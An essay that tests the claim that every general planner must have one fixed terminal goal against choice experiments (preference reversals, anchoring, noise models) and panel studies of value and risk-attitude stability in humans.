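# Stable Core Values Beneath Unstable Choices in Humans

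## The claim that a planner must have a goal, and the human counterexample

Core values are general standards, such as honesty or security, that people seem to carry from one situation to the next. Research on these values is hard to reconcile with a large body of research on choice. People choose differently when an experimenter rewords a question, mentions an arbitrary number beforehand or changes the other options. Yet some of their values, loyalties and refusals appear to last for decades. One possible explanation is that each person has a small stable core beneath their unstable choices.

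Whether people have stable core values also bears on a dispute about AI. Some writers on AI hold that any general planner must have terminal goals, meaning things it wants for their own sake, because it has to score its plans by something. This claim covers planners of every kind, so people are a fair test of it. They can plan towards almost anything, and experimenters have long studied their choices.

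### Planning as search

In this argument, planning means a search over candidate plans. The planner predicts the likely outcomes of each plan using a world model, which is whatever it uses to make those predictions. It then scores each outcome by a standard, V, and chooses the plan with the highest expected V. Whatever serves as V is the planner's evaluation target.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, divides means-end reasoning into the same parts, a forecast of consequences and a preference over ends. Its example of human planning is a person who makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk. Planning "in general" means being able to link steps across different domains in this way.

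The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* puts numbers on the scheme. Someone's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or withhold it. He scores her survival at 1 and her death at 0. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected score of each action is the sum, over the outcomes, of score times probability:

- give penicillin: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
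- withhold penicillin: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

He gives her the drug. Without the scores, he would still know the odds, but he would have no reason to act on them either way.

The case also shows the difference between terminal and instrumental goals. Her survival is a terminal goal for him. The injection is an instrumental goal, which he wants only as a means to her survival. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Instrumental goals therefore depend on beliefs, and they can appear and disappear within minutes while the terminal goal stays the same.

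Whether a goal is terminal or instrumental depends partly on the person who holds it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the examples of a hedonist, whose terminal goal may be happiness, and a deontologist, whose terminal goal may be to act on a moral law. A goal can also be both terminal and instrumental. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) uses the example of someone who wants to go for a two-mile run. She may want it simply to be out running, for her health, or for both reasons. "Terminal" describes how a person wants something, so the same run can be terminal for one runner and instrumental for another.

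The argument that a planner must have a goal has two steps. First, a system that plans must have some way of scoring its options, V, because without scores a search cannot choose between them. Second, if the system wants high V only as a means to something else, then there is a further standard behind V, and perhaps another behind that, until the chain ends at something the system wants for its own sake.

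### Two readings of the claim

The argument that a planner must have a goal supports a weak conclusion much better than a strong one. The weak conclusion is that every episode of planning uses some V, which may differ between episodes. The strong conclusion is that a planner uses the same V in every episode, and that this V is not itself a means to something else.

An ordinary Saturday shows how the two readings differ. A woman plans the quickest round of three shops before they close. In the afternoon she works out a seating plan that keeps two quarrelling uncles apart at dinner. In the evening she plays chess with her young son and looks several moves ahead for a line that keeps the game close. She scored her options by time in the first plan, peace at the table in the second, and her son's fun in the third, so the weak reading holds for all three. Perhaps a single standard, such as her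 family's happiness, lies behind them all, but anyone who thinks so needs evidence about her beyond the fact that she planned well.

Several commentators, including Anscombe and Geach, have accused Aristotle of making this mistake at the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, by moving from "every pursuit aims at some end desired for itself" to "some end desired for itself is the aim of every pursuit". Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends him by reading Aristotle as starting from two separate assumptions, that there is an end for the sake of which we pursue all the others and that there is an end we pursue for the sake of nothing further. Vranas proves that together they imply that exactly one end meets both descriptions. The strong reading of the claim that a planner must have a goal has the same two parts, and neither implies the other. For example, a person might want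 several things purely for themselves without having a single goal that everything else serves.

Vranas also argues that a chain of ends does not have to stop somewhere, because a finite chain can form a circle. Someone may work to pay for holidays, take holidays to stay healthy, and look after her health so that she can work. One objection is that a person in such a circle never gains anything she really wants. Vranas answers that she may also want some of these things for their own sake, even though each is a means to another. The regress argument alone therefore does not prove that there is a goal that is a means to nothing else, which the strong reading requires.

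The same gap shows up in the mathematics of general agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe an agent as a rule that takes in two things, the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. To count as general, the agent must succeed at every goal in a large set, up to n sub-goals deep, with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent could work out from its choices how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate misses it by at most

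√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound shrinks as n grows, so an agent that handles long tasks must contain an accurate world model. The theorem has no counterpart for V. The goal is an input that changes from task to task. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine or else find an engineer. General competence implies a world model but doesn't require a permanent goal, although an agent with one lasting goal of its own could also satisfy the definition.

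A defender of the strong reading could combine the woman's three standards into one: score by minutes when shopping, by peace when seating guests, and by fun at chess. This standard fits her choices, but one could be constructed the same way to fit any behavior. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) points out that even a bottle cap "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A standard assembled afterwards from whatever happened cannot be used to predict what will happen next. For the strong reading to have any content, V must be something the planner actually uses, and an observer must be able to describe it without listing the planner's choices.

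Hubinger and colleagues themselves define planning algorithms as those that search for plans that do well on some objective, which is the weak reading. In a footnote, they treat it as a reasonable working assumption that search comes with coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives.

One argument for the strong reading does not depend on planning. It concerns wrapper-minds, which are planners whose outermost loop pursues one fixed goal and uses every other skill to serve it. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues that a process such as evolution or machine training tends towards minds of this sort when it selects for the same thing across very varied environments, because any set of rules of thumb will fail in some of them. The essay explicitly bases its case on the selection process and denies that every intelligent being must converge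 on this design. It also allows that the process may have stopped halfway in humans. Even on this account, which favours the strong reading, people may plan in general without a single V.

### The human counterexample

If the strong reading were true, a person who can plan towards nearly anything would have one V behind all her plans, and her choices should reveal it. But choice experiments have found that many human preferences are constructed, meaning that people form them while answering or choosing, so the wording of the question affects the result. A standard that changed with the wording would hardly be a single standard. Either people are not general planners, which is difficult to believe, or general planning does not require a single lasting V.

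Carlsmith (2023), in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, describes two ways a mind can be goal-directed. In a clean mind, one part holds the goal and another uses knowledge and reasoning to pursue it. If the goal were replaced, the second part would pursue the new one just as well. In a messy mind, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires triggered by local circumstances, and an observer would struggle to sort these into terminal goals, instrumental goals, skills and beliefs. Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction, and he treats it as a matter of degree.

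He suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle, between clean and messy. They have what he calls a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine", so a person given a description of an unfamiliar task can reason her way to a decent first attempt. But they also act in messier ways. For example, a man who had no wish for cookies walks past the jar and finds his hand in it, a therapist or a chief executive relies on gut instinct, and someone follows the maxim that honesty is the best policy without ever calculating whether honesty serves her final goals in the case at hand.

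The mess is not always a failing. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat a colleague who reasons out each trade, although the same instincts would mislead the trader in cryptocurrency. The engine also can't always be separated from what its owner cares about. Carlsmith imagines two equally able men who apply for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred simply enjoys the tasks. Bob will probably do the job worse, however hard he tries, because horror and pity get in his way. These are illustrations and not experiments, but the maxim about honesty raises a difficulty for anyone who looks for V in core values. Honesty might be something a person ultimately wants or a rule she applies without consulting anything deeper, and the two can look alike from outside.

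*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on AI risk, draws a second distinction, between internal coherence and behavioural flexibility, which helps to specify what people seem to lack. A rat might learn to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food. If it later starts six steps away, and walks six steps and presses the lever, an observer predicts it better by treating it as seeking food than as repeating a movement. The rat is internally coherent, meaning that its parts work together towards one end. If it also finds its way round barriers that the experimenter puts in its path, it is behaviourally flexible.

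Coherence and flexibility can each occur without the other. A cactus is coherent because all of its growth serves survival, including the spines that keep grazing animals off. But it has almost no flexibility, since it keeps growing spines even in a greenhouse where nothing will ever graze. An ant infected with a certain parasite feeds itself by day and climbs to the top of a blade of grass at night, where a grazing animal may swallow it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. Over a whole day, the ant's behaviour has no stable goal. The essay also describes a system that pursues a series of inconsistent goals and overcomes every obstacle to each in turn. This system, the most relevant case here, is flexible but not very coherent.

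The human counterexample is the suggestion that people are, to some extent, planners without a single overall goal. The essay defines coherence relative to a set of circumstances, so a person may be coherent over an afternoon's errands and much less so over a decade. Similarly, the essay argues that even if an AI system pursues some outcome in each episode, it may not pursue the same outcome in all of them.

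The proposed rescue accepts the experiments but places the lasting V in a person's core values, treating the unstable preferences as only local standards for particular choices. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* has a scene that makes this idea attractive. A man wants chocolate, so he wants to drive to the shop, so he wants his car keys in his pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. An observer who saw only the keys would think him fickle, but he wanted chocolate throughout. Perhaps much of the apparent inconsistency in the laboratory is also a change in means while the aim stays the same. But the man changed course because he learned something, whereas a person who reverses her choice after a rewording has learned nothing new about the outcomes. To explain her reversal, a defender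 of the rescue has to add that the wording led her to misjudge which option served her core values.

Looking for such a core requires distinguishing preferences, values and commitments. A preference ranks particular options, such as taking the train tonight over driving. A value, such as honesty or security, is a standard that applies across many choices and seldom specifies a particular option. A commitment is something a person has bound herself to, like caring for a disabled brother or never working for an arms manufacturer, and does not reconsider each time a tempting alternative comes along. A person could have shifting preferences and firm commitments without contradiction, and it is an open question whether her values behave more like her preferences or her commitments.

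### What a stable core would have to do

It is easy to say that people have stable core values, but hard to say what evidence would count against that claim. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure a system's goal-directedness objectively, whether from its behaviour or its internal states. One response is to look for narrower properties that researchers can check. To serve as the V of the strong reading, a core would have to pass four tests: persistence, invariance, control and determinacy.

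For the core to persist, a single V for all episodes must be the same at age thirty and at sixty, or at least change so little that it would rank most plans the same way. Having a terminal goal is not enough, because people can acquire terminal goals and lose them. Schmidtz describes Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but doesn't know which. She chooses surgery, and in time she pursues it for its own sake. Her planning never faltered, even though she achieved her original aim of settling on a career and a new final end replaced it. Nor is it enough for people to keep their places relative to one another. If everyone in a survey came to care less about security by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same even though every one of them had changed.

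A core passes the test of invariance if rewording the outcomes does not change it. V scores outcomes, and an outcome stays the same however someone describes it. "Nine patients in ten survive" and "one patient in ten dies" report the same result, so the brother with the penicillin should reach 0.9 from either sentence. If a person's choice changes between two such descriptions, the change is a framing effect. Either her standard depends on the wording, or something other than her standard determined her choice.

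Core values control behavior only if they guide choices. A person might report the same values every year, however the question is worded, and act on something else. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives an example of why ordinary conduct can hide this. One program plays noughts and crosses by searching for the best move, and another looks its moves up in a giant table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. Then the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anyone. Similarly, a person who is honest wherever honesty is customary may just be following custom. Evidence of control therefore has to come from situations where the core value conflicts with the easy or habitual option. The essay's view is that many people are goal-directed even though no goal built into the brain selects their actions.

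Determinacy, finally, is the capacity to settle conflicts. The bare scheme gives every outcome one number, so it always yields a ranking, if only a tie, whereas a list of values may not. For example, a doctor might have to choose between telling a dying patient the plain truth and telling a softened version. In an illustrative scoring, the plain truth gets 0.9 on honesty and 0.2 on kindness, and the softened version gets 0.2 and 0.9. If honesty has a weight of 0.6 and kindness 0.4, the plain truth wins by 0.62 to 0.48. If the weights are swapped, the softened version wins by the same margin. A doctor who has sincerely held both values all her life still has no V for this decision until something fixes the weights. If the conversation of the moment fixes them, her preference is still constructed on the spot, but at the level of the weights.

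The tests can conflict. A standard as broad as "be a good person" would almost certainly last and survive rewording, but it decides very little. "Never sell the family farm" completely settles one question but has no bearing on most of the other questions its holder will face.

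## Choice experiments: preferences that shift with the question

Someone with a single stable V should rank two options the same way whether she chooses between them or puts a price on each. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance. It means that her preferences should stay the same when an experimenter changes how he asks for an answer, not only when he changes how he describes the outcomes. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments in which people violate this requirement.

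### One pair of bets and two answers

In a study published in 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- the P bet: an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- the $ bet: a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

The two bets are worth the same on average, since (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips and (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips. The P bet is safer, offering a likely but modest win, while the $ bet offers an unlikely but large one.

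Participants first chose one of the two bets and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher, which is a preference reversal: choosing one option but pricing the other higher.

A person who sticks to this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman would rather play the P bet, but values it at 8 chips and the $ bet at 14. An experimenter sells her the $ bet for 14 chips, swaps it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for 8. She is 6 chips poorer and holds neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people persisted long enough to be used as "money pumps" in this way.

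Economists were reluctant to believe in these preference reversals. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants, which did little more to eliminate the reversals. According to Slovic, the reversals finally disappeared in two 1990s studies that used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

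A reversal could mean that a person's preferences run in a circle, or that her prices don't match her choices. To find out which, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sum of cash between the person's two prices. For the woman above, it might be 11 chips. If she prefers the 11 chips to the $ bet, her price of 14 was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she prefers the $ bet to the cash and the cash to the P bet, her preferences are circular, because she chose the P bet over the $ bet. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the $ bet.

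Reversals probably happen because a question about money draws attention to the money in the bet. People seem to start from the largest prize and adjust downwards too little for the poor odds. In line with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. Reversals also occur without any risk. Offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

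Choosing between options leads people to favour whichever attribute seems most important. In one problem, people compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked simply to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because there are nobler reasons for choosing clean air, while a better computer brings a shop price to mind.

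Lives and clean air are closer to core values than casino chips are. A participant in the highway study may have cared about both lives and public money for decades without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. As with the doctor torn between honesty and kindness, caring about both did not determine how much weight each should get, and the way the question was asked helped set the weights.

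Slovic takes such results as evidence that people construct preferences rather than merely report them. A pan balance and a sliding scale give the same result for which of two objects is heavier, because the objects have a weight before anyone measures them. Choosing and pricing give predictably different results, and neither is a better measure of the true preference, so the word "overpricing" describes only the direction of the gap. Slovic also quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that there may be nothing for people to maximise, because no common measure covers their many goals. If Krantz is right, only the weak reading of the claim about planners holds for people.

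### Prices from a social security number

Preference reversals could occur even if people know roughly what things are worth and only distort the figure when they answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether people have such a figure at all. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine and a keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, an identification number unrelated to the products. Each student then stated the most they would pay for each product. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so careless answers could cost students money.

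The digits acted as an anchor, an arbitrary starting number that pulls later answers towards it. The table compares the average prices stated by the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
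| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They knew which item in each pair was better, but apparently didn't know how much either was worth to them in dollars.

In Ariely and colleagues' explanation of the mixture, a student whose number ends in 25 might find anything from $5 to $30 acceptable for the average wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle, she might say yes or no. If she says yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and from then on the rare wine must be worth more than $25 to her. All her later prices will be in a sensible order, and so will those of a classmate who started from $8. To an economist watching how either of them responds to differences in quality, the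 responses would look the same as those of a buyer with settled values. He would see the arbitrary part only by comparing people who started from different numbers.

The same pattern appeared when participants knew what they were pricing. In five further experiments, students listened to an unpleasant sound before pricing more of it or trading it off against something else. In one version, groups bid against each other, and the lowest bidders had to listen in return for payment. Before the bidding, the experimenters asked some groups whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for a dollar. The 10-cent groups then asked on average for 24, 38 and 67 cents to hear 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and the dollar groups asked for 47 cents, $1.32 and $2.11. Both demanded more for longer sounds, as people who disliked the noise would, but the dollar groups demanded much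 more at every length.

The effect also appears without money. In another experiment, people traded minutes of the sound against doses of a drink made from vinegar and Gatorade. They would put up with an average of 82 seconds of the sound to avoid the drink if their first question mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it mentioned three. But an anchor that changed the price of the sound did not change where people ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk.

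So the experiments leave many rankings intact, but they show that the rates at which people trade one thing for another shift with the question. This is a serious gap for a general planner, because V has to give the size of a difference as well as its direction. To weigh a small chance of something very good against a large chance of something fairly good, a planner needs to know how much better the first is, and a ranking doesn't include that information.

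The original study probably found a larger anchoring effect than is typical. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Yoon, Fong and Dimoka ran new versions of the experiment with 392 students and combined the results with the earlier data (*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, 2019). They found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original study. Raising the anchor by $10 raised the stated price by about $2.30 on average. The effect was stronger when the anchors were prices that people might plausibly pay.

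*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from across the social sciences, reports a large effect overall but a smaller effect, or none, when the anchor is a random number or the answers carry incentives. The social security study had both features. Together, these results suggest that irrelevant numbers can change the prices people give, though seldom threefold.

### Settling on a preference

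Most people do not feel that they construct their preferences when they choose. Much of the evidence that they do comes from tasks that require absolute values or difficult trade-offs, where people rely on whatever comparison is at hand. All of that evidence is compatible with people also having inherent preferences, which are stable likes and dislikes that do not come from the context. Someone might even be disposed to like a product that nobody has made yet. On this view, inherent preferences should matter more when a person experiences a thing than when she reads a description of it.

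The sound experiments partly support this idea. People who had heard the noise agreed that longer was worse, and the anchor did not change how they ranked it among other annoyances, but it still changed the price they put on it. Whether people like an experience is not always fixed in advance either. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec present three studies in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

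Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are, so a newcomer's erratic choices are a poor guide to what she wants. Reversals disappear in markets with repetition and feedback, which fits this hypothesis well.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied what kind of practice makes preferences more stable. Their 84 participants evaluated unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness, length and the payment for listening. One group first read descriptions of the sounds, and another read the descriptions and heard the sounds. A third group made easy choices between sounds that differed only in payment, and a fourth made choices that required trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices between pairs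 of new sounds and afterward rated each sound. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often the choices contradicted these ratings.

The groups' totals did not differ significantly. Contradictions became rarer over the 45 choices in every group except the one that had started with hard choices, and Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs had settled that group's preferences earliest. The people who had started with easy choices felt surest of their preferences but contradicted themselves more than those who had started with hard ones, so people's confidence in their preferences is weak evidence that they know what they want.

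In another of their studies, 39 students chose among microwave ovens, three at a time. In the first half of the session, 60% of choices contradicted the ratings the students gave at the end, and in the second half 49% did. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two times in three, so the students did little better than chance in the first half and were still often inconsistent in the second.

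These results show that people become more consistent, as we would expect if they were discovering what they want. But we would also expect this if their preferences were hardening around an arbitrary first answer. One way to distinguish discovery from hardening is to start two groups from different arbitrary answers. As people gain experience, the groups should converge if they are discovering what they want, whereas hardening should make each group consistent at its own level.

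Ariely and colleagues found the second pattern. Over nine rounds of bidding for the sound, the bids of the groups that had started from 10 cents and from a dollar did not converge, while bids within almost every group drew closer together. In a further experiment, some students heard three different sounds with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, and others were given the same anchors in reverse order. By the last sound, everyone had seen all three amounts, but the first affected their bids more than the most recent. Students who had started at 10 cents and had just seen 90 asked for 45 cents on average, compared with 63 cents for those who had started at 90.

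This evidence favours hardening, but only for small sums and sessions of about 25 minutes. Years of real purchases might correct what nine rounds do not. The market studies that removed preference reversals don't settle the matter either, because a person facing penalties for inconsistency can become consistent by changing either her price or her choice. Hoeffler and Ariely also describe a third process besides discovery and hardening, in which the taste itself changes. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, start with lighter and sweeter kinds, and later come to prefer bitter ones. They may have had no hidden liking for bitterness at the start.

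The origin of a preference is the smaller problem for V, since a value that began by accident could still last for life and guide every later plan. The larger problem is that the preferences that become stable seem to be narrow. A student who once paid $25 for a wine has a precedent for buying wine, but it may not help her much in deciding what to pay for a holiday.

### Stable utility, read with noise

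The rival explanation keeps a fixed V and blames the instability on error. In economics V is usually called utility. Each time a person considers option A, she acts on u(A) + ε, where u(A) is its fixed utility to her and ε is a random error that is zero on average. She picks A over B when its noisy value is higher. If the difference between the two errors has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance that she picks A is

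Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is better by half of σ, she picks it 69% of the time. Two separate choices between the same options will then disagree 43% of the time, although her utility never moves. Noise of this kind easily explains why people contradict themselves on repeated questions, and it could also make their scores on risk tasks drift between one year and the next.

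Random errors can produce mostly one-sided reversals if choosing is noisier than pricing. Suppose that everyone in the casino slightly preferred the $ bet, but choosing was so noisy that they picked it only a little over half the time, while pricing was less noisy and they priced it higher 88% of the time. With independent errors, about 0.5 × 0.88 = 44% of people would choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher, and about 0.5 × 0.12 = 6% would do the opposite. This is close to the figures that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported, without any change in anyone's V. Part of the overpricing that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found might also be noise, since they analysed only reversals, and an accidentally high price makes a reversal more likely.

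O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) start from this idea in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Their weakest version of the noise theory requires only that each person tend to favor the same option in both tasks. Someone who picks the safer option more than half the time must also price it higher more than half the time, but the overall percentages don't have to match.

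The highway safety results fail even this test. Only 4% of the matching answers favoured the programme that saved more lives. Anyone who truly preferred that programme would have favoured it at least half the time, so at most 8% of people can have truly preferred it. The other 92% would have chosen it no more than half the time, so at most 8% + 46% = 54% of people should have chosen it, but 67% did. Unless chance differences between the groups were large, the method of asking changed which programme some people tended to favour.

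The noise theory initially fits the evidence on bets better. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70 to 80% of them, people appeared more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as expected from the older literature. But 80 to 90% were statistically consistent with stable preferences, even under the strictest assumptions about noise.

That result depends on a weak test. When the researchers linked each person's choices to her own prices and assumed normally distributed preferences and errors, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groupings and pricing did so in the other half, so the familiar one-sidedness also disappeared. The rejections could also mean that preferences or errors are not normally distributed. Still, anyone who defends a fixed utility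 with symmetric noise has to explain these cases.

Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, found stronger evidence that the errors are biased. They had 252 people value pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. Participants stated their values in four formats. In one, they named the prize that would make a 20% chance of winning it as good as the lottery they were valuing. In another, they named the chance of winning $30 that would be as good as that lottery.

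Each format produced its own pattern, although a person with fixed preferences should rank the lotteries the same way in all four. For the pair above, most people valued the riskier lottery more when they answered in money and the safer one more when they answered in chances. When the chance of winning $30 was close to the safer lottery's chance of winning, as with an 18% chance of $30 against a 20% chance of $27, these two formats gave the opposite result. Wherever the formats disagreed overall, at least half of the participants contradicted themselves, mostly in the direction of the overall pattern, which independent errors that average out cannot produce.

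In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person has fixed preferences but struggles to compare a lottery with certain prices, and her stated value drifts towards the prices that are hardest to compare. The level of a single valuation is therefore unreliable, but the difference between two valuations can be informative if both are equally hard to make. The anchoring experiments showed a similar pattern of arbitrary levels and orderly differences, although Ariely and colleagues took it as a reason to doubt that people had fixed underlying values.

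Other researchers also combine noise with systematic distortion. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022) explain how the prices people offer for lotteries vary with the size of the prize by assuming that people have an imprecise mental picture of it. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) timed people's choices and found that those involved in reversals took significantly longer than the others. This would be expected if the two bets were close in value and the evaluations noisy, but their explanation requires overpricing as well as noise. *Noise and Bias*, a talk from March 2026, models people as mixing noisy maximisation of value with simple shortcuts, an approach that two experiments supported.

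Adding bias to the noise theory helps it fit more of the data but makes it harder to distinguish from the construction theory. If the error depends on the format of the question, both theories predict that the format will change the answer. They differ over whether one set of utilities, together with a separate account of the errors, can predict choices in untested formats. If researchers had to refit the utilities for every format, the utilities would only summarize what a person had already chosen.

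Some inconsistency may not be error. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) had people choose repeatedly between the same pairs of lotteries. People switched more when prominent features of the lotteries favored different choices, for instance when one lottery had the better chance of a top prize and the other had the smaller risk of the worst outcome. Task difficulty and mental load did not explain the switching. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people vary their choices because they know they cannot reach a definite answer. If so, these people's preferences fail the test of determinacy.

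## Panel studies: how far values and risk attitudes last over years

In a panel study, researchers ask the same people the same questions again after months, years or even decades, and compare the answers. This can show whether a person still wants the same things ten years later, which most of the experiments above cannot do because they were over within an hour.

A single survey is a poor substitute for a panel study because it can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. If sixty-year-olds care less about pleasure than twenty-year-olds do, people may lose interest in pleasure as they age, or the older generation may never have cared much about it. Amsterdam researcher Ingmar Leijen checked this with a panel that followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. *What we find important changes over time* (VU Amsterdam, 2025) reports that Millennials valued pleasure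 much more than the oldest members did. But people in their twenties valued it just as much at the end of the study as at the start, which suggests a difference between generations.

### What a retest correlation measures

Panel researchers usually report a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if people's scores on two occasions line up perfectly and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. Suppose three people rate the importance of security at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and ten years later at 4, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1, so their rank-order stability is perfect, even though every rating has risen by 2 and the average has risen from 4 to 6. If the later ratings had instead been 6, 4 and 2, the average would have stayed at 4 but the correlation would have been −1. A core value that persists should show both a high correlation and a steady average.

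If scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 between two waves of a panel, then for two people picked at random, whoever scored higher the first time will score higher again about 80% of the time. The figure is 70% for a correlation of 0.6 and 58% for 0.25, compared with 50% by chance.

A low correlation does not prove that people have changed, because random error also lowers it. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that does not come from such error. If the measure is equally reliable on both occasions and the errors are independent,

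observed correlation = reliability × correlation between people's true levels.

If chance accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores on a gambling task, the reliability is 0.25. The retest correlation will then be about 0.25 even if nobody's attitude to risk has changed. This is the noise theory applied to choices made years apart. Researchers can separate error from change if they measure people at least three times, because error lowers the correlation as much after one year as after ten, while lasting change usually lowers it further as time passes.

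### Risk attitudes: steady descriptions and noisy choices

A planner with a single lasting V should have a lasting attitude to risk, since V fixes how much better a large win is than a small one. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 panels with 579,114 respondents to find out whether people have one. The panels contained 358 measures of three kinds:

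- self-descriptions, such as whether someone is generally willing to take risks
- reported habits, such as how many alcoholic drinks she had in the past week
- behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon

The researchers calculated 74,264 retest correlations and fitted a model that separates random error from real change. Average reliability was 0.61 for self-descriptions, 0.60 for habits and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Reliability varied widely among habits, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Correlations for self-descriptions and habits fell as the years passed, but part of each seemed to last. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age and, overall, almost as stable as the main personality traits.

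The behavioural tasks are the measures most like the experiments with bets, and a person's result on one of them poorly predicts her result the next time. Most of this inconsistency seems to be noise. The correlations between repeated results were low even over short intervals and fell relatively little over longer ones, as we would expect if the tasks measure a fairly steady attitude with a lot of error.

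The different measures also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. Self-descriptions had the highest average correlation among themselves, at 0.41, compared with 0.21 for habits and 0.20 for tasks. Measures of different kinds correlated at about 0.1 or lower on average.

Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed, which suggests that unreliable measurement isn't the main reason they disagree. A rough calculation with their averages supports this. If all the measures captured a single attitude to risk, self-descriptions should correlate with reported habits at about √(0.61 × 0.60) ≈ 0.60 and with tasks at about √(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39. Both figures are far above the observed 0.1. Tasks are so noisy that two of them measuring the same thing would correlate at only about 0.25. The observed correlation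 was 0.20, so they may largely measure the same thing, but unreliably.

All of this is compatible with a single V. A woman might drive fast because she loves speed and invest cautiously because she has three children, and one V could include both reasons. Habits also depend on opportunity, such as access to a car, and some are addictions. A laboratory task may partly measure how good someone is with numbers. Still, knowing that someone has called herself a risk-taker for twenty years helps surprisingly little in predicting which lottery she will pick.

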